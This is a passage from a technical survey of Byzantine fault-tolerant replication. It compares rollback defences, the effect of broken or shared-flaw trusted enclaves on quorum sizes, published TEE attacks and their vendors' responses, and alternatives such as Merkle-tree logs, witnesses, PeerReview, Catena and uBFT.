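This arrangement largely resolves the dilemma of whether to raise the counter or save the file first. Suppose a replica votes in epoch 7 and its host later restores a file from epoch 6. The counter is still at 7, so the replica resumes in epoch 7 and does not vote there. It does the same after a harmless crash between raising the counter and saving the file. The replica cannot tell the two events apart, but in either case it misses only one vote.

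A second counter records whether the replica was the leader when it stopped. A restarted leader can then move to a new epoch, collect the latest log from f+1 replicas and resume without waiting for an election.

*Chimera* compares these approaches in versions of the same Raft software. The test ran 21 replicas on a local network and restarted ten of them, each with 5 gigabytes of log entries to recover.

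| Recovery method | Time to rejoin | Extra work in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Load the saved state, with no rollback protection | 6.15 seconds | None |
| Group-kept counter for every update, as in Engraft | 6.32 seconds | Two rounds of communication per counter update |
| Join as a new member, as in CCF | 117.02 seconds | None |
| Recover from peers, as in Achilles | 24.53 seconds plus two epochs | None |
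| Chimera | 6.43 seconds, or about 18 without its faster log recovery | Counter updates only when the epoch or the leader changes |

Chimera's throughput was about 10% higher than the unprotected version's on an emulated wide-area network, and 68% higher on a local network at f = 1. The gains come from writing the log to disk in the background, not from the rollback protection itself. The unprotected version waits for each write to finish. Chimera can safely delay the writes because its replicas recover missing entries from each other.

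Chimera's prototype used a counter based on Narrator, so it still depends on a group of machines to store the value. Chimera also assumes that no more than f replicas fail at once and that hosts do not run cloned enclaves.

Leinweber and Hartenstein found fundamental problems with recovering TEE-based replicas in fully asynchronous networks. A protocol can avoid these problems only by relying on bounded message delays for liveness.

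### Flawed designs or flawed implementations

Gupta and colleagues list rollback as a main weakness of 2f+1 protocols. They argue that these protocols assume a module's data survives on a malicious host, but many implementations use SGX, which does not guarantee this. Bessani and colleagues acknowledge that several later designs left the problem largely unaddressed, but they blame the implementations, because storing state in a sealed file puts it outside the trusted module and violates the shielding condition that hybrid models require. They point to TPM counters and Hybster's restart rule as ways to keep a 2f+1 protocol safe.

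Wen and colleagues exclude rollback from Raftel's fault model and similarly argue that defences against it do not change the quorums. This is true if the module has a counter that never loses its value, but not for every defence. Pallas needs 2u extra replicas to allow for crashed modules, and Dinis and colleagues' read quorums grow after restarts.

Bessani and colleagues have the stronger case on safety. The proof that 2f+1 replicas are enough relies on a module that never certifies two messages with the same number, but an enclave that reloads old files can do so. However, their defence of Hybster counts ordinary reboots towards f. A group of three waiting for one replica to return cannot tolerate another fault, so its advantage over a larger group depends on how often machines restart and how quickly the operator can restore them.

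Gupta and colleagues' alternative uses 3f+1 replicas. It is less sensitive to a rollback of the leader's module because its larger quorums still share a correct replica even if the module certifies two proposals for the same slot. In *Chimera*'s tests, a 3f+1 version of Raft with a trusted counter at the leader had about 10% lower throughput than the unprotected 2f+1 version when f was small, and about 20% lower at f = 20.

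## When trusted modules are broken, and broken together

A rollback makes a genuine module certify two messages with the same number. An attacker who extracts the module's signing key can get the same result without restarting the module, even if its counter is persistent. In both cases the module is broken, meaning that its host can obtain valid certificates for conflicting messages.

### One broken module can split the service

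Suppose five replicas, A to E, run MinBFT with f = 2, so a quorum has three members. A is the leader and has a broken module. The other four are correct.

1. A certifies request x as number 47 and sends it to B and C. It also certifies request y as 47 and sends it to D and E.
2. The network delays all messages between B and C on one side and D and E on the other.
3. B and C each count three votes for x, A's and their own two. They execute x, and the client who sent it receives three matching replies, from A, B and C.
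4. D and E do the same with y.

No correct replica detects a gap in A's numbers. A single Byzantine replica has split a group that should survive two of them.

Choosing a larger f does not help. Two quorums of f+1 drawn from 2f+1 replicas can share only the leader, with f correct replicas in each quorum. With f = 10, the leader can send x to ten correct replicas and y to the other ten. PBFT with seven replicas, which is also designed to tolerate two faults, remains safe with the same leader because its quorums of five share at least three replicas.

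The broken module can belong to any replica, since each one takes its turn as leader. An attacker who can delay messages can bring that replica's turn forward by making the correct replicas time out. A bigger group withstands more hacked hosts, but it also contains more modules, and one broken module is enough to break the protocol. *SplitBFT* (Messadi, Becker and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists protocols of this kind as tolerating f faulty hosts but no faulty enclaves.

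### How many replicas b broken modules require

Quorum arithmetic also covers the cases between 2f+1 and 3f+1. Let b be the number of faulty replicas whose modules are also broken (b ≤ f). The other f − b faulty replicas have working modules, which limit them to one valid vote per slot. A flawed module in a correct replica does not count toward b, because its host never requests conflicting certificates. If an outsider steals that module's key, the replica counts as faulty.

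Two quorums of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f. Up to b of the shared replicas may vote twice, so there must be at least one more:

n − 2f ≥ b + 1, or n ≥ 2f + b + 1.

Under partial synchrony, no protocol can work with fewer than 2f + b + 1 replicas. If there are only 2f + b, an attacker can divide them into two groups of f and one group of b that contains all the broken modules. The network delays messages between the two groups of f. Each must be able to decide without the other, which may have crashed, so each decides with the help of the group of b. That group supports x to one and y to the other, so they decide different values. Wen and colleagues used a similar division for systems in which some replicas have no module, although in those systems everyone knows which replicas lack one.

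| Faults to survive (f) | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | – |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

With f = 2 and b = 1, six replicas use quorums of four. Suppose the leader A has a broken module and F is faulty but has a working module. A can get x accepted with votes from F, B and C. A then has only three votes for y, its own and those of D and E, because F's working module prevents it from casting a second valid vote. MinBFT would also need the larger quorums for view changes, so that at least one report comes from a replica that cannot hide its votes.

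The same formula appears in earlier work on a different problem. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes omission failures, in which a machine fails to send required messages but sends no incorrect ones, from commission failures, which are all other failures. UpRight stays correct and keeps running with up to u failures, of which at most r are commission failures. It needs 2u + r + 1 machines to order requests, which is six for u = 2 and r = 1, as in the table.

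The two bounds match if a faulty replica with a working module counts as an omission failure and one with a broken module counts as a commission failure. This classification is reasonable for ordering, where receivers discard any message that the certificates and attached evidence do not support. It is wrong for results, because a Byzantine host can send a client a wrong answer even if its module works. The client therefore still needs f+1 matching replies, and UpRight's saving from executing requests on only u + r + 1 machines does not apply here.

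The formula also assumes that a broken module can certify messages only in its own name. This is not true of Hybster and CheapBFT, whose modules share one secret key, so a broken module can certify messages in another's name. If certificates made with that key are the only proof of who sent a message, adding replicas does not help.

### Separate flaws and shared flaws

An operator might add one replica to guard against one broken module. Whether this works depends on whether modules break independently. Suppose f = 2, an attacker controls two hosts, and each host's module has a 1% chance of being breakable.

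| Replicas | Broken modules it survives | Risk of a split, separate flaws | Risk of a split, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | About 2% | 1% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the modules have separate flaws, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99² and the chance that both break is 0.01², so the sixth replica cuts the risk about 200-fold. If they share a flaw, both break or neither does, and the sixth replica does not reduce the risk. Only a seventh replica does, and with seven the service no longer needs the modules for safety.

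Shared flaws are the more realistic assumption for identical hardware, because processors of one design have the same design errors and machines with the same firmware have the same bugs. In 2025, for example, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor, which made it possible to load malicious microcode. The maker's root key is another shared point of failure. Verifiers accept an attestation report because a chain of signatures links it to that key, so anyone who obtained the key could certify any number of fake processors.

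*Proteus* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could compromise every TEE of one type in a cloud region between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. *DuoBFT* points out that requiring a TEE also leaves operators fewer kinds of hardware to choose from.

The table covers only an attacker who controls two hosts. If one cloud company runs all the machines, a rogue administrator may control every host, and a flaw shared by all the trusted modules then leaves no trustworthy replica. Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues concede that there may be no feasible way to tolerate a bug that gives an intruder control of all the replicas.

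### What published attacks achieved

The Foreshadow attack, published in 2018, extracted SGX's attestation keys using software alone. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. Intel responded with microcode updates. In *Teedao*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) place Foreshadow in a long series of attacks on Intel and AMD hardware and expect new ones to keep appearing as manufacturers patch the old ones.

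Several attacks disclosed in 2025 relied on physical access to the server's memory. In one of them, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive data from protected cloud servers. The attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. The same researchers had previously broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

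WireTap, disclosed at about the same time, extracted attestation keys from SGX. With such a key, an attacker can run a program outside an enclave while making it appear to run inside one on genuine hardware. A post on the Polkadot forum, *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, quotes the researchers as saying they had demonstrated security breaks in software from Secret Network, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

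Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory with an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel and that the attack takes three minutes. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They could also run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks for its graphics processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report for Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its code measurements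 were nonsensical.

Forged attestation reports can do more damage to a replicated service than one broken module can. In Hybster, a forged report could persuade the administrator to send the shared key to a fake module, whose owner could then imitate every other module. In a network that admits anyone with a valid report, one attacker could register many fake replicas and exceed any fault limit. WireTap recommends against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes on attestation alone.

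### The makers' replies

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of what its products protect against. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. A software update would not be enough, because the attacks exploit memory encryption that is built into the processor and always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext.

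Intel updated its certificate revocation lists after the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a stolen Intel key. Verifiers that download the new list can reject the fakes, but the researchers' sample tool used a stored copy of the old list and continued to accept them. Revocation also helps only once somebody knows that a key has been stolen.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible when a bank rents servers from a cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security and staff, but it is a serious limitation when each replica belongs to a different company, because a machine's owner has the physical access these attacks need. By their makers' account, these TEEs are not the tamper-resistant hardware that A2M's designers wanted to protect against malicious owners.

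An attacker has to carry out a physical attack on each machine separately, so physical attacks are less likely than a firmware flaw to break every module at once. The intermediate group sizes in the 2f+b+1 table are useful against an attacker who can reach only one or two machines, but of little use against a flaw that works remotely on every machine.

### Keeping the critical part small

A brief failure of the trusted part can do lasting damage. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2009), in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity*, return to the example in which two faulty replicas out of four lead the correct replicas, r0 and r3, into different histories. If an operator later repairs one faulty replica, the group is back within its limit of one fault. But the other faulty replica can still confirm r0's history to some clients and r3's to others. Each client needs only two matching replies,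 so the deception can continue indefinitely.

They argue that over decades every fault limit will eventually be exceeded, and propose giving different parts of a system different limits. Their key-value store, Bonafide, has three tiers:

- The bottom tier answers read requests and holds new entries until the next update. It runs all the time, and any number of replicas may be faulty.
- The middle tier adds the waiting entries using a Byzantine protocol. It runs only briefly and at intervals, and fewer than a third of the replicas may be faulty.
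- The top tier is a small trusted store that only the middle tier can change. It must never fail on any replica.

This reduces the time during which an attacker can corrupt the data, and it keeps the trusted part small enough to verify. Bonafide still has no defense against a broken trusted module. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues expect operators to replace the trusted hardware and its cryptography before attacks on them become practical, which is expensive and depends on accurately forecasting when that will happen.

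### Dividing a replica into compartments

SplitBFT, by Messadi and colleagues, allows enclaves to be Byzantine. It uses PBFT's 3f+1 replicas and divides the protocol within each replica among three enclaves. The Preparation enclave orders requests, the Confirmation enclave checks that a quorum has accepted the order, and the Execution enclave runs the requests and replies to clients. An enclave acts on the output of another type of enclave only when it has matching messages from 2f+1 replicas, so one faulty enclave cannot mislead it.

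A SplitBFT service remains consistent if up to f enclaves of each type are faulty, even if attackers control the software around the enclaves on every machine. With four replicas, an attacker can corrupt the Preparation enclave on r0, the Confirmation enclave on r1 and the Execution enclave on r2 without making the service inconsistent, whereas PBFT would lose its guarantees with two compromised replicas. Messadi and colleagues proved SplitBFT's safety with the verification tool Ivy. The service can still stop if more than f machines are faulty, and a single faulty Execution enclave can leak confidential data.

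The design protects against bugs in the code inside the enclaves, but it assumes that SGX works and excludes side-channel attacks. A flaw in SGX could break all three enclaves on every replica. Some software bugs could also affect more than one enclave, because each has about 2,900 to 3,000 lines of code, of which 2,430 are types and data structures they all share. Messadi and colleagues suggest writing different versions of the enclaves to reduce this risk. Each enclave is also much larger than a trusted counter, which they wrote in 439 lines.

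On four cloud machines, SplitBFT with grouped requests reached about 64% of PBFT's throughput for a key-value store and 55% for a blockchain application. Moving data in and out of the enclaves accounts for much of the difference.

### Mixing hardware types

TeeDAO, by Xu and colleagues, addresses hardware flaws by using several types of TEE in one group. It follows the messaging service Signal, which divides the secrets for its key recovery service among different enclave types and cloud providers. TeeDAO is meant for services that run for years, while manufacturers discover flaws and operators replace machines.

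TeeDAO uses TEEs mainly to protect secrets and to decide which servers may take part. They do not reduce the number of replicas, since TeeDAO orders requests with HotStuff on n = 3t+1 servers, where t is the number that may be compromised at once. TeeDAO splits each secret into shares, and t+1 shares are needed to reconstruct it. An attacker who controls only a server's operating system can block messages but cannot read the server's share.

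When a maker revokes a TEE version, the servers vote to remove the affected machines. They also refresh the shares periodically, which makes stolen old shares useless. One agreed list determines who may vote, hold shares and take part in computations, so a removed server loses all three powers.

TeeDAO assumes that each type of TEE needs its own exploit and that no more than t servers are compromised at once. Xu and colleagues tested a prototype on three types: Intel's SGX and TDX, and Hygon's CSV. With the required 3t+1 servers split among three types, at least one type must run on more than t servers, so a flaw affecting every server of that type would exceed the limit. The group therefore needs at least four types, unless different versions of the same type fail separately. SGX and TDX also share a maker, and TEE.fail affected both.

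The design also depends on makers disclosing flaws. A flaw that the maker considers out of scope may never lead to a general revocation, even if attackers can use it.

### Two levels of confirmation

DuoBFT and Proteus let clients decide how much to trust the modules. DuoBFT has 3f+1 replicas with trusted counters and offers two kinds of confirmation. The faster one takes f+1 votes for a block of requests. The slower one, which does not rely on the counters, takes 2f+1 votes for both that block and the next. Replicas use the same votes for both confirmations. They need 2f+1 reports to change the leader.

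A broken module threatens only the faster confirmation, but it can do more harm there than in a group of 2f+1. Two sets of f+1 votes no longer have to overlap, so the protocol relies on the leader's counter to prevent conflicting proposals. With f = 2 and seven replicas, a leader with a broken module could send three different blocks to three pairs of correct replicas and get all three confirmed.

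Proteus, by Mishra and colleagues, can also repair such a split. Each replica runs entirely inside a TEE. In normal operation, replicas commit a batch of transactions once a majority has voted for it, as in a crash-tolerant protocol. In the background, they audit committed batches with a Byzantine protocol, which needs no messages of its own because each batch contains a hash of the one before it, so a vote for a batch also counts for all earlier ones.

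One example has five replicas, R1 to R5, with R5 as leader. An audit needs votes from four of them:

1. R1, R2 and R5 vote for batch A, which commits it.
2. R1, R3 and R5 vote for batch B. R3's vote also counts for A, which now has four votes.
3. R5 includes proof of those four votes in batch C. When C also receives four votes, A is audited.
4. All five replicas vote for batch D, which is audited at once.

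In Proteus, the number of replicas N must be at least 2u + s + 1, where u is the number that may fail while the service keeps running and s is the number that may be compromised without causing conflicting audits. This is again 2f+b+1, except that s may be larger than u. The example uses u = 1 and s = 2, which requires five replicas. If two of the five fall silent, Proteus may halt, while MinBFT keeps running on the same number of machines. However, MinBFT's replicas can diverge if one module breaks, whereas two compromised replicas cannot make Proteus's audits conflict.

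Proteus reached 345,000 transactions per second with seven replicas, while a version of Raft with signatures reached 520,000 with five. Most of this gap comes from the two extra replicas, since Proteus reached 87% of the Raft version's throughput when both used seven. Compared with Autobahn, a fast Byzantine protocol, Proteus had 11% lower audited throughput and 15% lower audit latency.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a compromised leader that sent conflicting batches to two halves of the group. Both halves kept committing transactions for more than two seconds, while audits stopped almost immediately. The replicas then timed out and chose a new leader, which made them all adopt one history. Service returned to normal about ten seconds after the attack began, but some committed transactions were undone. A bank could therefore accept small transfers when they commit and wait for the audit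 on large ones. In a test application, waiting for the audit took 1.7 times as long as waiting for the commit.

To account for shared flaws, Proteus groups replicas into platforms and assumes that all replicas on a platform can be compromised together. With one replica per platform, two platforms are enough to keep audits consistent if one is compromised, but the service needs four to also keep running. TeeDAO would likewise need four hardware types. With three replicas per platform, the service needs 12 replicas to survive one compromised platform and one additional crash.

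These numbers depend on the operator correctly judging which machines belong to separate platforms. Mishra and colleagues tested a deployment on five platforms that was designed to survive the compromise of one. Three of the five used AMD's SEV-SNP in different regions, and the researchers counted them as separate because many TEE attacks require physical access. A flaw that attackers could exploit remotely on all AMD machines would compromise all three at once.

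## Public logs and broadcast channels instead of trusted hardware

A single flaw in a widely used processor can break every trusted module that depends on it. Mechanisms such as public logs, broadcast channels and shared memory restrict equivocation without such a module.

Public logs and broadcast channels can make 2f+1 replicas enough only if they stop one of a faulty leader's two conflicting votes before any replica acts on it. If the leader votes for different requests in its messages to two replicas and a log exposes this an hour later, both replicas have already executed those requests and answered their clients. MinBFT's check for gaps in the leader's message numbers stops the conflicting vote in time.

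### Merkle-tree logs

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A dishonest or hacked certificate authority can issue a certificate to an impostor, but if every certificate has to appear in a public log, the site's real owner can find the false one. CONIKS applies a similar idea to directories of users' public keys.

These logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For a log with entries a, b, c and d, let h_a be the hash of a, and so on. Then

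h_ab = h(h_a ‖ h_b), h_cd = h(h_c ‖ h_d), root = h(h_ab ‖ h_cd).

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* defines two proofs that clients can request, and lets them fetch both at once:

- **An inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. For c, it consists of h_d and h_ab. The client hashes c, combines the result with h_d to get h_cd, and combines that with h_ab. If the outcome matches the signed root, c is in the log. With a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.
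- **A consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the client knows the root from when the log had three entries, which was h(h_ab ‖ h_c). The proof consists of h_ab, h_c and h_d. The client rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match, a, b and c are unchanged.

A2M's chained digests also commit a server to its history, but linking an old entry to the latest digest requires the hash of every later entry.

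### One log, two versions

Both proofs compare a client's view with the same client's earlier view, so they cannot reveal that another client has received a different log. Suppose an operator works with a dishonest certificate authority and keeps two trees. It shows a bank the entries a, b, c and d, but shows the bank's customer a, b, c and e, where e is a false certificate for the bank's website. The customer's browser receives a valid inclusion proof for e, while the bank searches its own version and finds nothing wrong.

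Two different signed roots for four entries prove the fraud to anyone who holds both. Clients can therefore protect themselves by gossiping, that is, passing on the roots they have received. But Tomescu and Devadas point out in *Catena* that an attacker may delay gossip indefinitely, so clients may detect the fraud late or never.

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn et al., 2004) presents a file system for untrusted servers that has a similar limit. It provides fork consistency, which means that clients can detect any tampering or inconsistency as long as they see each other's changes. If the server hides one of Alice's changes from Bob, it can never again show either of them the other's later changes without exposing the fork. Alice and Bob can then discover the problem by talking briefly, but until they do, each works with files that lack the other's changes.

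Fork consistency makes a split easier to prove but does not prevent it, so it does not let a replicated service run on fewer replicas.

### Witnesses that sign before clients accept

Clients don't need to rely on gossip if they accept only roots that independent witnesses have signed. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof, so an honest witness never signs roots from both versions of a forked log.

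The client must still decide how many signatures to require. PBFT's quorum arithmetic also applies, so the system needs at least 3b+1 witnesses to tolerate b dishonest ones.

If two of three witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness can help the operator get both versions accepted. Requiring all three signatures prevents this, but then any one witness can halt the log. Requiring three signatures from four witnesses solves both problems. A service that used witnesses to run on three replicas would therefore depend on a separate group of four machines, as with ROTE's counters.

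Web certificates may move towards this model. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a proposed standard still in draft in July 2026, responds to the growing size of certificate logs. Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more entries, and the public key and authority's signature that each entry now contains may both become larger. Each certificate authority would log everything it issues and sign views of its own log. Other parties, called cosigners, would check that the log operates correctly and add their signatures, and may also keep a full copy. A certificate would then consist of these signatures and an inclusion proof. The draft keeps this proof short by defining subtrees, which cover only part of a log but which a client can check against the whole.

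A browser would receive the cosigners' signatures with the certificate, before it trusts the site. How well this prevents a forked log depends on how many cosigners the browser requires and how independent they are.

### Auditing messages afterwards or approving them first

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) extended tamper-evident logs to every machine in a distributed system. In one example, a server with 10 units of storage to lend promises 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each promise looks correct to the client that receives it, so the clients can detect the fault only by cooperating.

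In PeerReview, each machine keeps a hash-chained log of all the messages it sends and receives. Every message carries a signed hash that commits its sender to the log up to that point. The clients forward B's signed hashes to a group of other machines that act as B's witnesses. The witnesses regularly ask B for the log entries that connect these hashes:

- If B kept a separate log for each client, no single chain contains all the hashes, and the witnesses can prove that B cheated.
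- If B kept one log, the witnesses replay it through a correct copy of B's software and find that B promised 13 units out of 10.

A machine that ignores messages is only suspected of being faulty, because a slow network could have the same effect. The machine can clear itself by responding. Correct machines never obtain proof against another correct machine.

PeerReview needs only one correct machine among B and its witnesses, because anyone can check the evidence a witness provides. Approving a root in advance instead requires more than two-thirds of the witness group to be honest. But Haeberlen and colleagues note that PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct machine, and they concede that accountability alone is not enough where the damage is irreversible, such as when a cash machine pays out money.

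Auditing also uses a lot of bandwidth and computation. In a test with a peer-to-peer email system, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. With two witnesses each, file servers could handle only about a third as many requests, because every server also had to replay the work of two others. They could approach full speed during short bursts by postponing the audits.

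If PeerReview must catch every detectable fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces this to logarithmic growth. In a system of 1,000 machines of which 10% may be faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to be certain that at least one is correct. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, nine are enough if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses.

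*Nysiad*, by Ho, van Renesse and colleagues, blocks bad messages before other machines act on them. It is a practical successor to the translation by Ho, Dolev and van Renesse that turns crash-tolerant protocols into Byzantine-tolerant ones. Each machine has at least 3t+1 guards, including itself, and at most t of them may be faulty. To broadcast a message, the machine first sends the message's hash to its guards. It collects signed certificates for the next sequence number from all but t of them, then sends out the message with these certificates attached. As with PBFT's quorums, any two such sets include certificates from a common correct guard, which would not approve two conflicting messages.

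The guards also run copies of the machine's software to check that its messages are legitimate. If the machine processes some inputs and ignores others, the guards reject its next broadcast. A Byzantine machine can therefore do no worse than stop, which the original protocol already tolerates.

With the minimum number of guards, each broadcast takes 9t messages, and in simulations messages took about three times as long to arrive. Three replicas cannot use Nysiad to guard each other against one fault, because each needs four guards. The operator would have to add a fourth machine, and four machines are already enough to run PBFT.

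### Channels that deliver one message to everyone

A sender cannot equivocate if all participants receive everything it transmits in the same form. A shared cable or radio frequency can come close to this if everyone is in range and the sender cannot aim different signals at different receivers. With such a global broadcast channel, more than 2f participants are enough for agreement.

*On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) describes equivocation as a three-party act in which a faulty sender tells two correct recipients different things. Even a broadcast channel that reaches only two recipients at a time can therefore help prevent it.

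Considine, Fitzi and colleagues (2005), in *Byzantine Agreement Given Partial Broadcast*, calculated how much. They assume that any b participants, including the sender, share a channel that delivers the same message to all of them. One sender can then broadcast reliably to all n participants exactly when

2n/h < b + 1,

where h is the number of honest participants and n is greater than b. For ten participants, the condition gives these limits:

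| Participants per channel (b) | Share that must be honest | Most faults among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary links) | More than 2/3 | 3 |
| 3 | More than 1/2 | 4 |
| 4 | More than 2/5 | 5 |
| 5 | More than 1/3 | 6 |

*Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Majority using Bounded Broadcast* (Considine, Levin and Metcalf) gives a short proof of the limit for a sender S and three recipients, A, B and C, with three-party channels and two faults. The attacker imagines them in a chain, S₀–A–B–C–S₁, where S₀ and S₁ are copies of the sender that start with the values 0 and 1. Each transmission from the sender reaches two of the three recipients. Recipients to the left of the one it misses hear S₀, and those to the right hear S₁. Because the two ends of the chain hold different values, two neighbours in it must disagree. The attacker leaves those two honest and corrupts the other two. The honest pair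 cannot detect the deception, because no channel gives them different messages.

These theorems assume a synchronous network and no digital signatures. With signatures, broadcast would not need these channels. A replicated service also gains nothing from channels with more than three participants, because its clients need a correct majority to vote on results.

Jaffe and colleagues' results also apply to networks without a known delay bound. Two PBFT quorums must share a correct replica, but a three-party channel can take its place. If a faulty replica belongs to both quorums and must use one channel to reach a correct member of each, it cannot send those members different messages.

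With n = 2f + 1 replicas, the number of three-party channels has to grow with n³. Extra replicas reduce this to the order of n³/e² in the best arrangement, where n = 2f + e and e is between 1 and f. Seven replicas can tolerate three faults with any 33 of the 35 possible channels, but if three channels are missing, the outcome depends on which three. Suppose the missing channels are those that connect each of three faulty replicas to two correct replicas, y and z. The faulty replicas can then form a quorum of four with y for one request and another with z for a conflicting request.

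Designers can build such channels from multicast groups, shared cryptographic keys or trusted counters, although trusted counters again require a trusted module. The protocol must also force the sender to use the channel. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always be possible, although the two recipients can always prove the violation afterwards. If the protocol cannot enforce use of the channel, the channel deters equivocation but does not justify smaller quorums.

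### Bitcoin as a bulletin board

Catena, a system by Tomescu and Devadas, uses the Bitcoin blockchain as a public bulletin board. A Bitcoin transaction spends the output of an earlier one, and the miners who extend the blockchain allow only one transaction to spend each output. A Catena server places each log statement in a transaction that spends the output of the previous statement's transaction. To publish two versions of statement 7, the server would have to spend the output of statement 6's transaction twice.

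Posting statements on a blockchain is not enough without this link. A server could put conflicting statements x and y in two unrelated transactions and direct one client to x and another to y. Each client would find its statement on the blockchain and would not detect the conflict.

Clients need to know the log's first transaction but not the whole blockchain. In late 2016 they had to download about 35 megabytes of block headers, plus 600 bytes per statement, compared with about 90 gigabytes for the full chain. The server paid 7 to 12 US cents in fees for each statement.

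The main drawback is delay. The server can publish one statement every ten minutes, and clients should wait at least an hour before accepting it so that miners can add enough blocks to make a reversal unlikely. This is fast enough for a key directory that publishes a new root every few hours, but far too slow for most replicated services.

A service that can wait gets protection before its replicas act. Tomescu and Devadas suggest that servers that do not trust each other could submit operations to a shared Catena log and let the miners decide the order. The servers would not have to vote on it, much as the replicas in Correia and colleagues' wormhole design left ordering to their trusted modules.

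The servers would depend on Bitcoin's miners instead of trusted hardware. Catena assumes that honest miners control most of Bitcoin's computing power and that the log server does not collude with large miners. If the blockchain splits for long enough, clients can accept conflicting statements and discover the conflict only when the split ends. Using a Tendermint blockchain would bring back the one-third limit on Byzantine faults.

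### Shared memory with one writer per region

*uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) replicates a service across 2f+1 replicas and uses shared memory to prevent equivocation. It relies on RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory over the network without involving that machine's processor. The memory is divided into regions, each of which all replicas can read but only one can write to.

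Suppose a faulty leader A signs x for slot 7 and sends it to B, then signs y for the same slot and sends it to C.

1. B checks A's signature and writes a copy of the signed message to its own region.
2. B reads the other replicas' regions.
3. If B finds a different message that A has signed for slot 7, it rejects x. Otherwise it accepts x.

C does the same with y. Both replicas write before they read, so whichever writes later must find the other's copy. At most one of them can accept A's message, and both may reject. A cannot prevent the comparison by delaying messages between B and C, because B and C exchange the evidence through the memory. This is an example of what Ben-David and Nayak describe as unidirectional communication.

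The replicas use this method only when something goes wrong. Normally, each replica promises the others that it will accept only x for slot 7, and it accepts x once all the replicas have made the same promise. This fast path doesn't need signatures or shared memory, but a single silent replica blocks it.

To limit memory use, uBFT guarantees delivery of only each sender's most recent messages (128 in most tests). A replica that has missed older messages cannot check whether the leader used different message numbers to propose two requests for the same place in the order. It therefore needs f+1 replicas to sign a summary of the leader's past messages before it can continue.

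uBFT took 2.2 to 11 microseconds to prevent equivocation on its fast path, depending on message size, and about 86 microseconds on its slow path. A counter in an SGX enclave took at least 16 microseconds. A complete request took as little as 10 microseconds on uBFT's fast path, compared with at least 566 for MinBFT. On the slow path, uBFT was up to 52% faster than MinBFT, but up to 24% slower than a version of MinBFT whose clients also used SGX to avoid signatures. The test machines did not support SGX, so Aguilera and colleagues emulated its delays.

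These figures depend little on the speed of shared memory. The fast path does not use it, and on the slow path it took only 14 microseconds, or 3.5% of the total. Signatures took most of the slow path's time.

uBFT's trusted part consists of 2f_m+1 memory nodes, of which up to f_m may crash but none may behave arbitrarily. They store less than one megabyte for each service and none of the service's own data, so they are much simpler than a replica. But tolerating one fault of each kind takes three replicas and three memory nodes, or six machines, while PBFT needs four. In the tests, the same servers acted as replicas and memory nodes because hardware was limited. A real deployment would have to separate them, since an attacker who takes over a replica's machine might also control the memory on it.

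Users also have to trust the network cards that enforce the access rules. Researchers have found security flaws in current RDMA hardware, which Aguilera and colleagues expect manufacturers to fix.

### Where the fault limit moves

All the mechanisms that act early enough to justify 2f+1 replicas rely on something outside the group of replicas, and most of them set a fault limit for it:

| Mechanism | Stops conflicting statements before replicas act | Main assumption |
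|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree log with gossip | No | Clients eventually compare roots |
| SUNDR | No | Clients eventually see each other's changes |
| PeerReview | No | One correct machine among each machine and its witnesses |
| Witness signatures | Yes, if clients require enough of them | Fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest |
| Nysiad | Yes | Fewer than a third of each machine's guards are faulty |
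| Broadcast channels | Yes, if senders must use them | A channel never delivers two versions |
| Catena | Yes, after about an hour | Honest miners hold most of the computing power |
| uBFT | Yes | Memory nodes only crash, and fewer than half do |

For a single service, witnesses and guards bring back the 3f+1 requirement they were meant to remove, but sharing them among several services can save machines. An operator with ten services that must each tolerate one fault needs 40 replicas with PBFT. With three replicas per service and four shared witnesses that certify every vote, the operator needs 34 machines. But every vote must wait for the witnesses' signatures, and an attacker who controls two of the four witnesses needs only one faulty replica in a service to make its correct replicas disagree.

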